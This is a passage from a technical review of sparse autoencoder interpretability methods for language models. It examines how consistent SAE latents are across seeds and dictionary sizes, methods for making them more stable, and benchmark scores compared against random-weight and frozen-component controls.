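Here $a(p)$ is the activation for sentence $p$, and IO stands for indirect object. The activation is approximately the overall average plus one vector for each of the three attributes. To replace Mary with another name, one subtracts Mary's vector and adds the other name's.

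Makelov and colleagues then compared what SAEs and this dictionary could do, whether or not their directions matched. They tested whether the model could still perform the task using the reconstructions, whether editing a few latents could change one attribute without changing the others, and whether the latents' apparent meanings agreed with their effects. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences did well. TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs, a design that separates the choice of latents from their strengths, were about as good as the supervised dictionary at editing attributes. SAEs trained on general web text also had interpretable latents for the task.

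This is the most favourable result among the known-answer tests, and it comes from a real language model. However, the task is very simple, with sentence templates that each vary three attributes in a controlled way. The strongest results also came from SAEs trained only on such sentences, whereas SAEs are meant to find features that nobody has singled out beforehand. Even on this task, the SAEs tended to split what seemed to be one concept into many latents. The supervised dictionary sets a high standard of usefulness, but it isn't a known right answer, because GPT-2 might represent the task with other variables that work equally well.

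### When sparsity is a sufficient guide

In synthetic data, sparsity led to the true dictionary when the features were linear, overlapped little, and did not depend on one another, and when the SAE had a latent for each feature and an L0 equal to the number of active features. Under those conditions, moderate correlations did no harm. This is an advantage over VAEs with an independent prior, for which strong correlations made the correct answer worse than an entangled one however large the code was. But the conditions are hard to meet in a language model, which probably has more features than any SAE has latents. Many of its concepts also form hierarchies, and nobody knows its true L0.

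A user also cannot tell from the loss whether the conditions hold. When they fail, the wrong dictionary often has the better loss, as it did with a low L0 and with absorption, so explained variance at a given sparsity does not guarantee that the autoencoder has recovered the true features. Comparing L0 settings by the similarity of their dictionary vectors is a partial check that needs no labels, but it would not detect a latent that fails to activate on particular words.

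SAEs still usually find some of the known features, except in the most crowded synthetic data. They tend to find common features first, and in the chess and Othello models their latents jointly recovered most of the board. Sparsity therefore gives better evidence that a feature is present than that it is absent. If a latent for "starts with S" has been precise on labelled words, its activity on a new word is good evidence that the word starts with S, but its inactivity is much weaker evidence that the word starts with another letter.

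## Retraining with a different random seed

Retraining an SAE with a new random seed requires no list of true features, so researchers can do it on any language model. If a latent returns in every run, it at least does not depend on one run's starting weights. Published estimates of the share of latents that return range from under 2% to more than 90%, partly because researchers count different things and use different SAEs.

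### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs processed the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same latent in the other SAE with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, the SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Meta's larger Llama 3 8B model shared only 30%. The exact threshold has limited effect because the similarities formed two groups, close copies and largely unrelated pairs.

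The share of latents without a counterpart falls slowly as more seeds are added. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero, so some latents might stay unique no matter how many SAEs one trained.

Song and colleagues also studied Pythia-160M, but found a mean matched similarity of 0.80 between TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents. They present this as evidence that high consistency is achievable. A mean of 0.80 is compatible with a shared fraction of 42%, since as few as a third of the pairs could reach 0.7 if the rest fell just short. Their SAEs did agree more, however, since 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58.

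Several differences favoured the higher figure. Song and colleagues used dictionaries half the size, compared only the decoder vectors, and studied the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They also tried a range of training settings for each SAE design and kept the one with the highest agreement. But they used only 500 million tokens, which probably lowered the figure. A recipe chosen for consistency can reach 0.80, but an ordinary one could do considerably worse.

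Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, took one as an anchor, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match for each of the anchor's latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They found that 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

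Two studies of the same layer of Pythia-70M, a still smaller model, got very different results. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 64% of latents reappeared in both of two other runs. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, found that under 2% reappeared by the encoder-and-decoder rule. The stricter rule cannot explain this gap, because the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in another run was also much lower in the second study, at most 0.32 compared with about 0.79 in the first. Unrelated random vectors would give almost 0.2. Jedryszek and Crook used dictionaries twice as large, and differences in training probably account for much of the rest.

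| Study | Model | Latents | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner for encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Same | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average similarity of matched decoder vectors | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Chance of a decoder vector with similarity of at least 0.7 in another run | 0.75 |
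| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Such a decoder vector in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Same partner for encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | under 2% |

Even the higher figures may overstate how well independent runs agree. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained every run on the same data in the same order, which probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. A shared seed can also mislead people who don't know about it. Google DeepMind initialised every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, with the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that another team's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers depended on this.

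### Size, sparsity and training

When Paulo and Belrose varied one setting at a time, agreement fell as the dictionary grew and as the number of active latents $k$ rose, and it increased with training time. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stability fell as $k$ rose, from 62% of latents at $k=32$ to 50% at $k=80$. In the SAEs of Lim and colleagues, it fell from 56% at $k=128$ to 3% at $k=256$. Most latents at $k=256$ were dead (they never activated), but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. Paulo and Belrose take the effect of $k$ as a sign that absorption isn't the main cause of instability, because sparser SAEs have more absorption but agree better.

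In the first version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs trained with different seeds seem to diverge more as they get larger, and attributed this to the many local minima of the loss. But a larger dictionary trained on the same text gets fewer examples per latent, so undertraining could explain part of the effect. More training does not remove the instability entirely. In GPT-2, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

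Agreement also improves much more slowly than reconstruction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and matched each one to a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK, the share of latents that passed the encoder-and-decoder rule rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%. Yet with only 5 million activations, the reconstructions already preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. Anyone who stops training when reconstruction stops improving may therefore stop long before the latents have settled.

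This experiment varied the data rather than the seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the matched latents have the same position in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. Runs with different seeds might agree even less. The comparison also lacks a second SAE trained on 500 million activations, which makes it hard to tell how close 29% is to the highest agreement one could expect.

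Studies disagree about which activation function makes latents most consistent between runs. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents were stable in a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE of about the same sparsity, though the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (0.83 against 0.89). Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more consistent, and they point out that earlier studies, which matched more than 90% of latents between runs on GPT-2, had used ReLU SAEs with fewer latents. Song and colleagues instead found TopK and BatchTopK more consistent than every other design they tested. Many latents in their ReLU SAEs rarely activated and matched poorly, which lowered the average. The ranking may therefore depend on how well the training recipe keeps rare latents in use.

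### What the unstable latents contain

Some latents that don't reappear under a new seed still seem meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and tested whether the description predicted where the latent would activate. One latent activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was right 87% of the time. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and activated on fragments of words, often in other languages. Latents found in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a single run evidently misses some interpretable ones.

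Common latents reappear more reliably than rare ones. Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. But these two groups together contain only 160 of the roughly 16,000 latents, and across the rest the average rises only from 0.74 to 0.89 as latents become more common.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents tended to respond to the surface form of words. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 32% of those of stable latents. A typical unstable latent responded to "Tor" at the start of words, while a typical stable latent responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

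They then switched off randomly chosen stable latents and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for their lower activity. Switching off the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. This is reassuring for anyone who wants a broad description of the model, but less so for someone looking for a rare, dangerous behaviour, since a latent for that would also contribute little to an average over ordinary text.

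The unstable latents had structure that recurred across runs. Suppose that two runs each use a pair of vectors to cover the same plane, but the second pair is rotated by 60 degrees. Some individual vectors may then fail to match, although both runs have found the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a similar reproducible subspace in many more dimensions. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents accounted for a second run's unstable latents nearly as well as the second run's own main directions did.

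A synthetic test showed that such a region can cause instability. The data had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but those in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that the instability in GPT-2 has the same cause, and concepts that the network stores as curves could have a similar effect. By their measure, the unstable latents in GPT-2 share a region that fills about 60% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. That is more than 450 dimensions, so knowing that a latent lies in the region reveals very little about its meaning.

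Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which latents would return in other runs. Latents in crowded regions tended to be more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the reverse, because a crowded region leaves more freedom to rearrange the vectors. They measured crowding as a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, this measure alone would rank them correctly 82% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency and 87% for six statistics together.

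A latent in a crowded region might be more likely to match another by chance. To check this, Lim and colleagues compared when the matched latents activated. The median correlation between stable latents and their best matches was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best matches, so the stable latents had real counterparts. This check does not cover the unstable latents, which could still be different mixtures from a common region.

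A predictor fitted to Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as predictors fitted to those models directly. It also worked on GPT-2 after the researchers rescaled its inputs, though less well. SAE users might therefore be able to flag doubtful latents without retraining the SAE, at least for TopK designs like these.

### Similar dictionaries, different codes

A tool that monitors a model uses the sparse code, so it matters whether the same latents are active as well as whether the dictionaries match. Nelson and colleagues compared both in TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time. After the best one-to-one matching, the decoder vectors had an average similarity of 0.81. The number of latents active in both codes, divided by the number active in either, averaged only 0.40. At that average, about 23 of the 40 active latents in one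 SAE had an active match in the other.

The mismatch has two possible causes. Some latents may have no real counterpart, so the matching assigns them a partner that activates on other inputs. The encoders may also choose different latents even when the dictionaries agree, as the theorem on ambiguous codes allows. In one synthetic test, the dictionaries matched at 0.94 while the codes overlapped by 0.49. Replacing the encoders with a slower algorithm that picks latents one at a time raised the overlap to 0.91. But on Pythia-160M, the same algorithm lowered the overlap of the TopK codes from 0.40 to 0.35, so a better search for codes does not solve the problem there.

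Nelson and colleagues then made three changes to the SAE, each added to the one before:

- Signed codes keep the 40 values that are largest in size, whether positive or negative, so that one latent can do the work of two with opposite vectors.
- A penalty discourages similar vectors among latents that are likely to be active together.
- A five-step encoder refines its code instead of computing it in a single pass.

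| SAE | Synthetic: dictionary | Synthetic: codes | Pythia: dictionary | Pythia: codes | Pythia: reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| Signed codes | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| With the five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

With all three changes, agreement on the simpler synthetic data was almost perfect. On Pythia-160M, the signed codes helped a lot, but the penalty undid part of the gain, and the five-step encoder left the SAE slightly less stable than plain TopK. That encoder gave the best reconstruction, so lower error does not by itself make real SAEs more consistent. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, since the encoder is now flexible enough. In the image model DINOv2, the penalty increased the overlap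 of the codes from 0.52 to 0.59, but the five-step encoder reduced it to 0.36.

The synthetic test probably overstates the benefit of signed codes, because its true codes contained negative values. A plain TopK SAE cannot produce negative values, so it could not have represented the data properly however well it was trained.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

The number of latents is also an arbitrary choice, and changing it alters the dictionary even more systematically than changing the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared eight SAEs trained on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Its method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information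 already there and can only replace existing latents.

In GPT-2, latents with no close match in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction, so Leask and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.7 to separate new latents from duplicates. They moved step by step from the SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288 by adding the new latents and then swapping the others in groups. The reconstruction improved on average at each stage.

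Some of the latents that Leask and colleagues swapped in resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To see whether such latents could be split, they trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's dictionary vectors. It split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that small SAEs are incomplete and that the latents of large ones are often not basic units, so a larger dictionary is unlikely to yield a definitive list of features. They recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

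The case for incompleteness is the stronger of the two. The meta-SAE shows that the Einstein vector is close to a sum of other vectors. But a network could use Einstein as a single feature and still place its vector near those for "scientist" and "Germany", because all three make similar words more likely. A meta-SAE would break up that vector too. Testing whether the network uses the parts separately would require interventions.

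### Attempts to make SAEs more stable

The most direct remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the latents they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of independent runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It did slightly better on two standard tests and slightly worse on two others. The new SAE's stability is unsurprising, since they chose its latents for reappearing across runs, but the small loss in reconstruction quality is a useful result.

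However, pooling multiplies the compute needed for training, although a modest number of runs is enough. It also discards latents that appear in only one run, such as a well-described latent for legal citations. The further training made some of the chosen latents less reproducible again, apparently because less stable directions help with reconstruction.

Jedryszek and Crook instead added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs, this raised the fraction of live latents that were shared from under 2% to about 35%, but it also killed about 90% of the latents. In the SAE they examined most closely, 1,699 of 16,384 survived. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one.

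They also report that the penalty raised the success rate of steering, which means adding a latent's vector to the activations to change the model's output, from 6% to 13%. However, they left out 115 of the 300 latents they sampled from the penalised SAE because they could not get valid descriptions for them. Counting these as failures would reduce the 13% to 8%.

Other methods restrict the form of the dictionary. The archetypal SAE of Fel and colleagues (2025) ties each vector to examples from the training set. It improved stability in vision models, but Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with it on text. Wang and colleagues (2025) put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the activation, then a larger group, and so on. Matching algorithms already allow for reordering, so any gain in matched similarity must come from the extra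 reconstruction tasks. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related design, HierarchicalTopK, which must reconstruct well at several levels of sparsity. It reduced the unstable share from 10% to 3%, while explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876.

Training can also reward agreement directly. Mutual Feature Regularization, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. This may well produce better dictionaries, but the SAEs' agreement is no longer independent evidence that the features are real.

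### Agreement, quality and truth

In the 2019 experiments, the seed changed how good a VAE was, and nobody could recognise the better runs without labels. Retraining an SAE shows which latents reappear, and no labels are needed. The variation in SAEs' benchmark scores between seeds would therefore be a closer equivalent to the 41% of variance that the seed explained in 2019 than the 58% of latents that Paulo and Belrose could not match.

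A latent's reappearance under a new seed reflects something the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though many latents still received convincing automatic descriptions. An unstable latent is therefore more suspect than a stable one.

Still, a dictionary can contain the true features and disagree with other runs. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. Recovery of the true features was high, at 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. With extra latents, several can match the same feature about equally well, and different runs use the extras differently. When the dictionary was too small, with 80 latents for 800 features, recovery and agreement were both low, at 0.75 and 0.60. Low agreement on a real model could come from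 either situation, and the dictionary would need to shrink in the first case and grow in the second.

Agreement between runs also does not show that a dictionary is right. Principal component analysis gives practically the same directions every time on the same data, whether or not the network uses them as separate features. When features are hierarchical, such as "animal" and "dog", every run of a sparse autoencoder can likewise learn the same wrong dictionary.

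In GPT-2, the TopK SAEs with the fewest active latents (the lowest $k$) were the most stable across seeds. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in synthetic data that latents mix correlated features when L0, the number of active latents, is too low. Lowering $k$ until the runs agree could therefore produce latents that recur across seeds but still mix features.

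## Scoring features against random controls

The 2019 scores for VAEs required knowing the true factors behind each image. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model, so SAE researchers use substitute scores that they can compute without one. To find out what these scores measure, two research groups set part of the SAE or the whole network to random values, so that there should have been little to find, and then computed the scores.

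### The standard measures

The most widely used substitutes come from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs trained on language models. One test measures absorption, and another measures whether suppressing latents makes a model forget dangerous biology but not other subjects. The other six are more general:

- Loss recovered measures how well the language model predicts the next token when SAE reconstructions replace its activations. It equals $(H^*-H_0)/(H_{\mathrm{orig}}-H_0)$, where $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model's usual prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstructions, and $H_0$ is its loss with zeros in their place. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.
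- Automated interpretation tests whether a latent has a describable meaning. A language model reads texts that activate the latent and writes a short description. A judge, also a language model, then sees 14 texts, four that activate the latent and ten random ones, and uses the description to predict which are which. The score is the share of correct predictions.
- Sparse probing tests whether a few latents can detect a known concept, such as a profession or a positive review. It picks the $k$ latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a simple classifier on them. The main results use $k=1$.
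- RAVEL tests edits to facts. It copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" into "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. The score averages success at the intended change and success at leaving other facts alone.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for instance one that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession. It sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much the classifier's accuracy on profession improves.
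- Targeted probe perturbation trains a classifier for each of several classes and zeroes the latents most relevant to one class. The score is high if this damages that class's classifier and spares the others.

Loss recovered and automated interpretation need no labels. The other four metrics need labels for a few concepts that researchers chose in advance, so they cover only a small fraction of an SAE's latents, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. These labels are also weaker evidence than the known factors in dSprites, because knowing that a text is about a doctor doesn't establish that the network has a separate feature for doctors.

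The scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a useless SAE would get. In automated interpretation, a judge that always predicted "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time, because ten of the 14 texts are random. On probing, guessing scores 0.5, and classifiers that used raw coordinates of Gemma-2-2B's activations instead of latents scored 0.65. On RAVEL, an edit that changed nothing would average about 0.5, because it would fail at the intended change but leave everything else intact.

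### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues built three controls by restricting what an SAE can learn:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the dictionary vectors keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the encoder vectors keep their random starting values, so each latent responds to an arbitrary direction. Training adjusts only its threshold and its dictionary vector.
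- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the dictionary vectors can move, but training pulls back any vector whose cosine similarity to its starting value falls below 0.8.

They trained these controls and ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order. For the main Frozen Decoder results, they drew random vectors with the covariance of real activations, so the vectors tend to point in the directions in which activations vary most. This control therefore contains some information about the network, but none about individual features.

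The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

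Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results as 0.87 for the controls against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the control scores come from different controls, and no single control matched the trained SAEs on all three measures. The 0.69 on probing belongs to the Frozen Decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing, and the 0.73 on editing belongs to the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing.

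The interpretability scores come from a single run with 200 latents per SAE. The test used equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, so guessing would score 0.5. The Soft-Frozen Decoder did nearly as well as the trained SAE. The Frozen Encoder did much worse, with about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

Probing with one latent was the weakest test. With JumpReLU SAEs on the same layer, a Frozen Decoder tied with the trained SAE at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that a dictionary of 73,728 latents gives a probe many chances to find one that happens to correlate with a concept. Even so, the closest of 73,728 random vectors to any given direction in this space typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with it, so a latent can predict a concept moderately well without representing it. The trained SAE's advantage was larger with five latents, where its error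 rate was 15%, compared with 20% for the best control. The advantage was also larger at layer 19, where JumpReLU SAEs scored 0.81 with one latent, compared with 0.74 for their best control.

Causal editing is harder to interpret because the scores were often close to those of an edit that does nothing. On Llama-3-8B, training failed for one JumpReLU control, which explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Scores this close reflect the test's narrow range on that model more than the quality of the controls. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE reached 0.72, while the Frozen Decoder's 0.55 was only slightly better than doing nothing.

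The word "match" also understates the differences between the trained SAE and the controls. Over the three seeds, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons do not establish equal scores, because three seeds give little power to detect small differences. However, the Soft-Frozen Decoder was not significantly worse at editing in any of the six combinations of layer and SAE design.

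### A dictionary that stays near its start

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the strongest control overall, but it is only partly random. A dictionary vector $d$ of length one, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting vector $w$, has the form

$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is a vector of length one perpendicular to $w$. Training can choose $u$ freely, so the learned part has length 0.6 and accounts for 36% of the vector's squared length. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so $u$ can point almost exactly at that feature. The dictionary vector then has a similarity of about 0.6 to the feature, or up to about 0.68 if $w$ was the closest of the 73,728 starting vectors. Paulo and Belrose counted two latents as the same from 0.7.

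Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting vector is less than $10^{-315}$. This rules out close copies of arbitrary features, but dictionary vectors could still have a substantial learned component along those features. Training can also change the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. Automated interpretation and probing scores depend only on when latents are active and how strongly, so freezing the decoder restricts these scores only indirectly.

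Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The last row below shows a Frozen Decoder whose starting vectors they drew from a uniform distribution over directions, as they did for the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

| Minimum similarity to start | Maximum length of learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
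| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (Frozen Decoder) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

They conclude from the results for 0.80 to 0.95 that probing and editing scores depend little on how much the dictionary learns. The last row supports this for probing, where the fully frozen dictionary did slightly better than the partly frozen ones. But it is evidence against the conclusion for editing, where removing the last third of a unit of learned direction lowered the score by 0.12. A small learned component may be enough for good edits, but this drop suggests that some learning is needed.

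The limit of 0.8 came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of training, most dictionary vectors in one JumpReLU SAE were still close to their random starting values, yet explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs may get most of their accuracy from small adjustments to random vectors, a pattern known as lazy training, but they do not claim to have confirmed this.

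The retraining experiments suggest that lazy training is at most a partial explanation. If two runs start from unrelated vectors and both stay at a similarity of 0.8 to their starts, the learned parts can give them a similarity of only about $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of latents in Pythia-160M had a counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7, so those latents must have moved much further from their starting values.

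### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

Another kind of control leaves the SAE alone and randomises the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each:

- One version had random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix.
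- Another had the same kind of random weights but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the network's input and output.
- A third used the model's own weights from before training.
- The fourth was a trained model that received a fresh random vector for every token, so that even the same word never looked the same twice. Heap and colleagues expected interpretability to fall to chance here.

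The interpretability score measured how well a language model could use a latent's description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while scores for the version with fresh random inputs were near chance. Explained variance was also similar for trained and random weights in many settings. Loss recovered was not useful for the comparison, because a model with random weights predicts text badly whether or not an SAE's output replaces its activations.

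The overlap was not universal. Interpretability scores for random weights were relatively low in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers (2023). Each score also came from only 100 latents per SAE, though five random seeds on the smallest model give some indication of the uncertainty.

One additional measure did separate the trained networks. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token $t$ in its most strongly activating texts, and then the entropy

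$$-\sum_t p_t\log p_t.$$

The entropy of a latent's activity across tokens is zero if the latent responds to a single token, and grows as its activity spreads over more of them. In trained networks, this entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In networks with random weights, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. One latent in a random network responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which have only that spelling in common. A latent in the trained network responded to both "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development.

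Only the trained network had latents that combined high entropy with a good interpretability score, meaning that they responded to many different tokens for a describable reason. High entropy alone is not a sign of quality, because latents in the network with fresh random inputs also had high entropy from responding to many unrelated tokens. An average interpretability score doesn't show this difference, because latents that respond to a single word are easy to describe and also score well.

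Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons why SAEs find so much in random networks. The first is that text already has a sparse structure and random layers preserve it. If an input is a sparse combination $x=Dz$ of some underlying vectors, multiplying it by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z.$$

Only the directions change, and the sparse code $z$ stays the same. Heap and colleagues' other explanation is that random layers add sparse structure. In a toy experiment, they passed sparse and dense inputs through a small random network with a nonlinear layer. SAEs needed far fewer active latents to represent the sparse inputs than the dense ones, but the network's outputs were nearly equally easy to represent in both cases. They leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

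Under either explanation, the SAE may be describing the random network accurately. A random transformer still gives each word a consistent vector, so its activations contain word identity, and a latent for "Stark" is a correct finding about that network. The control shows that an interpretable latent need not reflect anything learned in training, but it doesn't show that the latent is an artifact of the SAE.

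### What interpretability scores leave out

Automated interpretation mainly tests whether a description fits the texts that activate a latent. If a latent for "harmful requests" failed to activate on half of all harmful requests, the test would rarely reveal this, because it compares activating texts with random ones, few of which would be harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test for such omissions directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent and had it write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. This method doesn't use a description, so bad wording cannot lower the score.

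They applied the test to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were good imitations, human raters compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with that latent's real examples. The raters judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the real examples, close to the 83% for new texts that did activate the latent.

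Only 82 of the 1,347 interpretable latents (6%) failed. But Tian and colleagues had first excluded rare latents and latents that stopped responding when their examples were shortened, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. They acknowledge that this may favour simpler latents, so the true share of insensitive ones could be higher. Across seven SAE designs, average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, even though larger dictionaries tend to score better on reconstruction and automated interpretation. Absorption, which becomes more common in larger SAEs, is one likely cause.

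Averaging over latents can hide a different problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that the usual average gives a latent that is barely active as much weight as one that dominates the code. They define the dominance of latent $i$ on input $x$ as its share of total activation,

$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x)|}.$$

In hundreds of SAEs across several designs and models, the most dominant latents were systematically less interpretable than the rest. They were also more redundant, meaning different latents had nearly identical dictionary vectors. An SAE could therefore get a good average score even if the latents that make up much of its code respond to several unrelated things. Zhang and Wang call this problem hidden polysemanticity.

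How much this matters depends on the SAE. The ten most frequently active latents accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input. In an SAE with 100 active latents of equal strength, any ten would account for 10%, so the median is not unusually high. But in some SAEs, the top ten accounted for more than 30%. Dominance measures a latent's share of the SAE's code, not its effect on the network's output, so a dominant latent may not be important to the network's computation.

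Zhang and Wang also criticise how some tests choose their texts. Suppose a latent responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles, but activates on only one token in 10,000. A random sample of texts may mention neither, in which case it cannot test any description of the latent. SAEBench avoids this by always including four activating texts, but if all four were about Socrates, the description "mentions of Socrates" would get a perfect score.

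### Undetected learning and absent learning

If a trained SAE and a random control get the same score, the score is poor evidence that the trained SAE has found the network's features. The trained SAE may still have found them, because the test may not be able to detect the difference. Showing that SAEs learn nothing useful would require a test that reliably detects real features and that trained SAEs fail.

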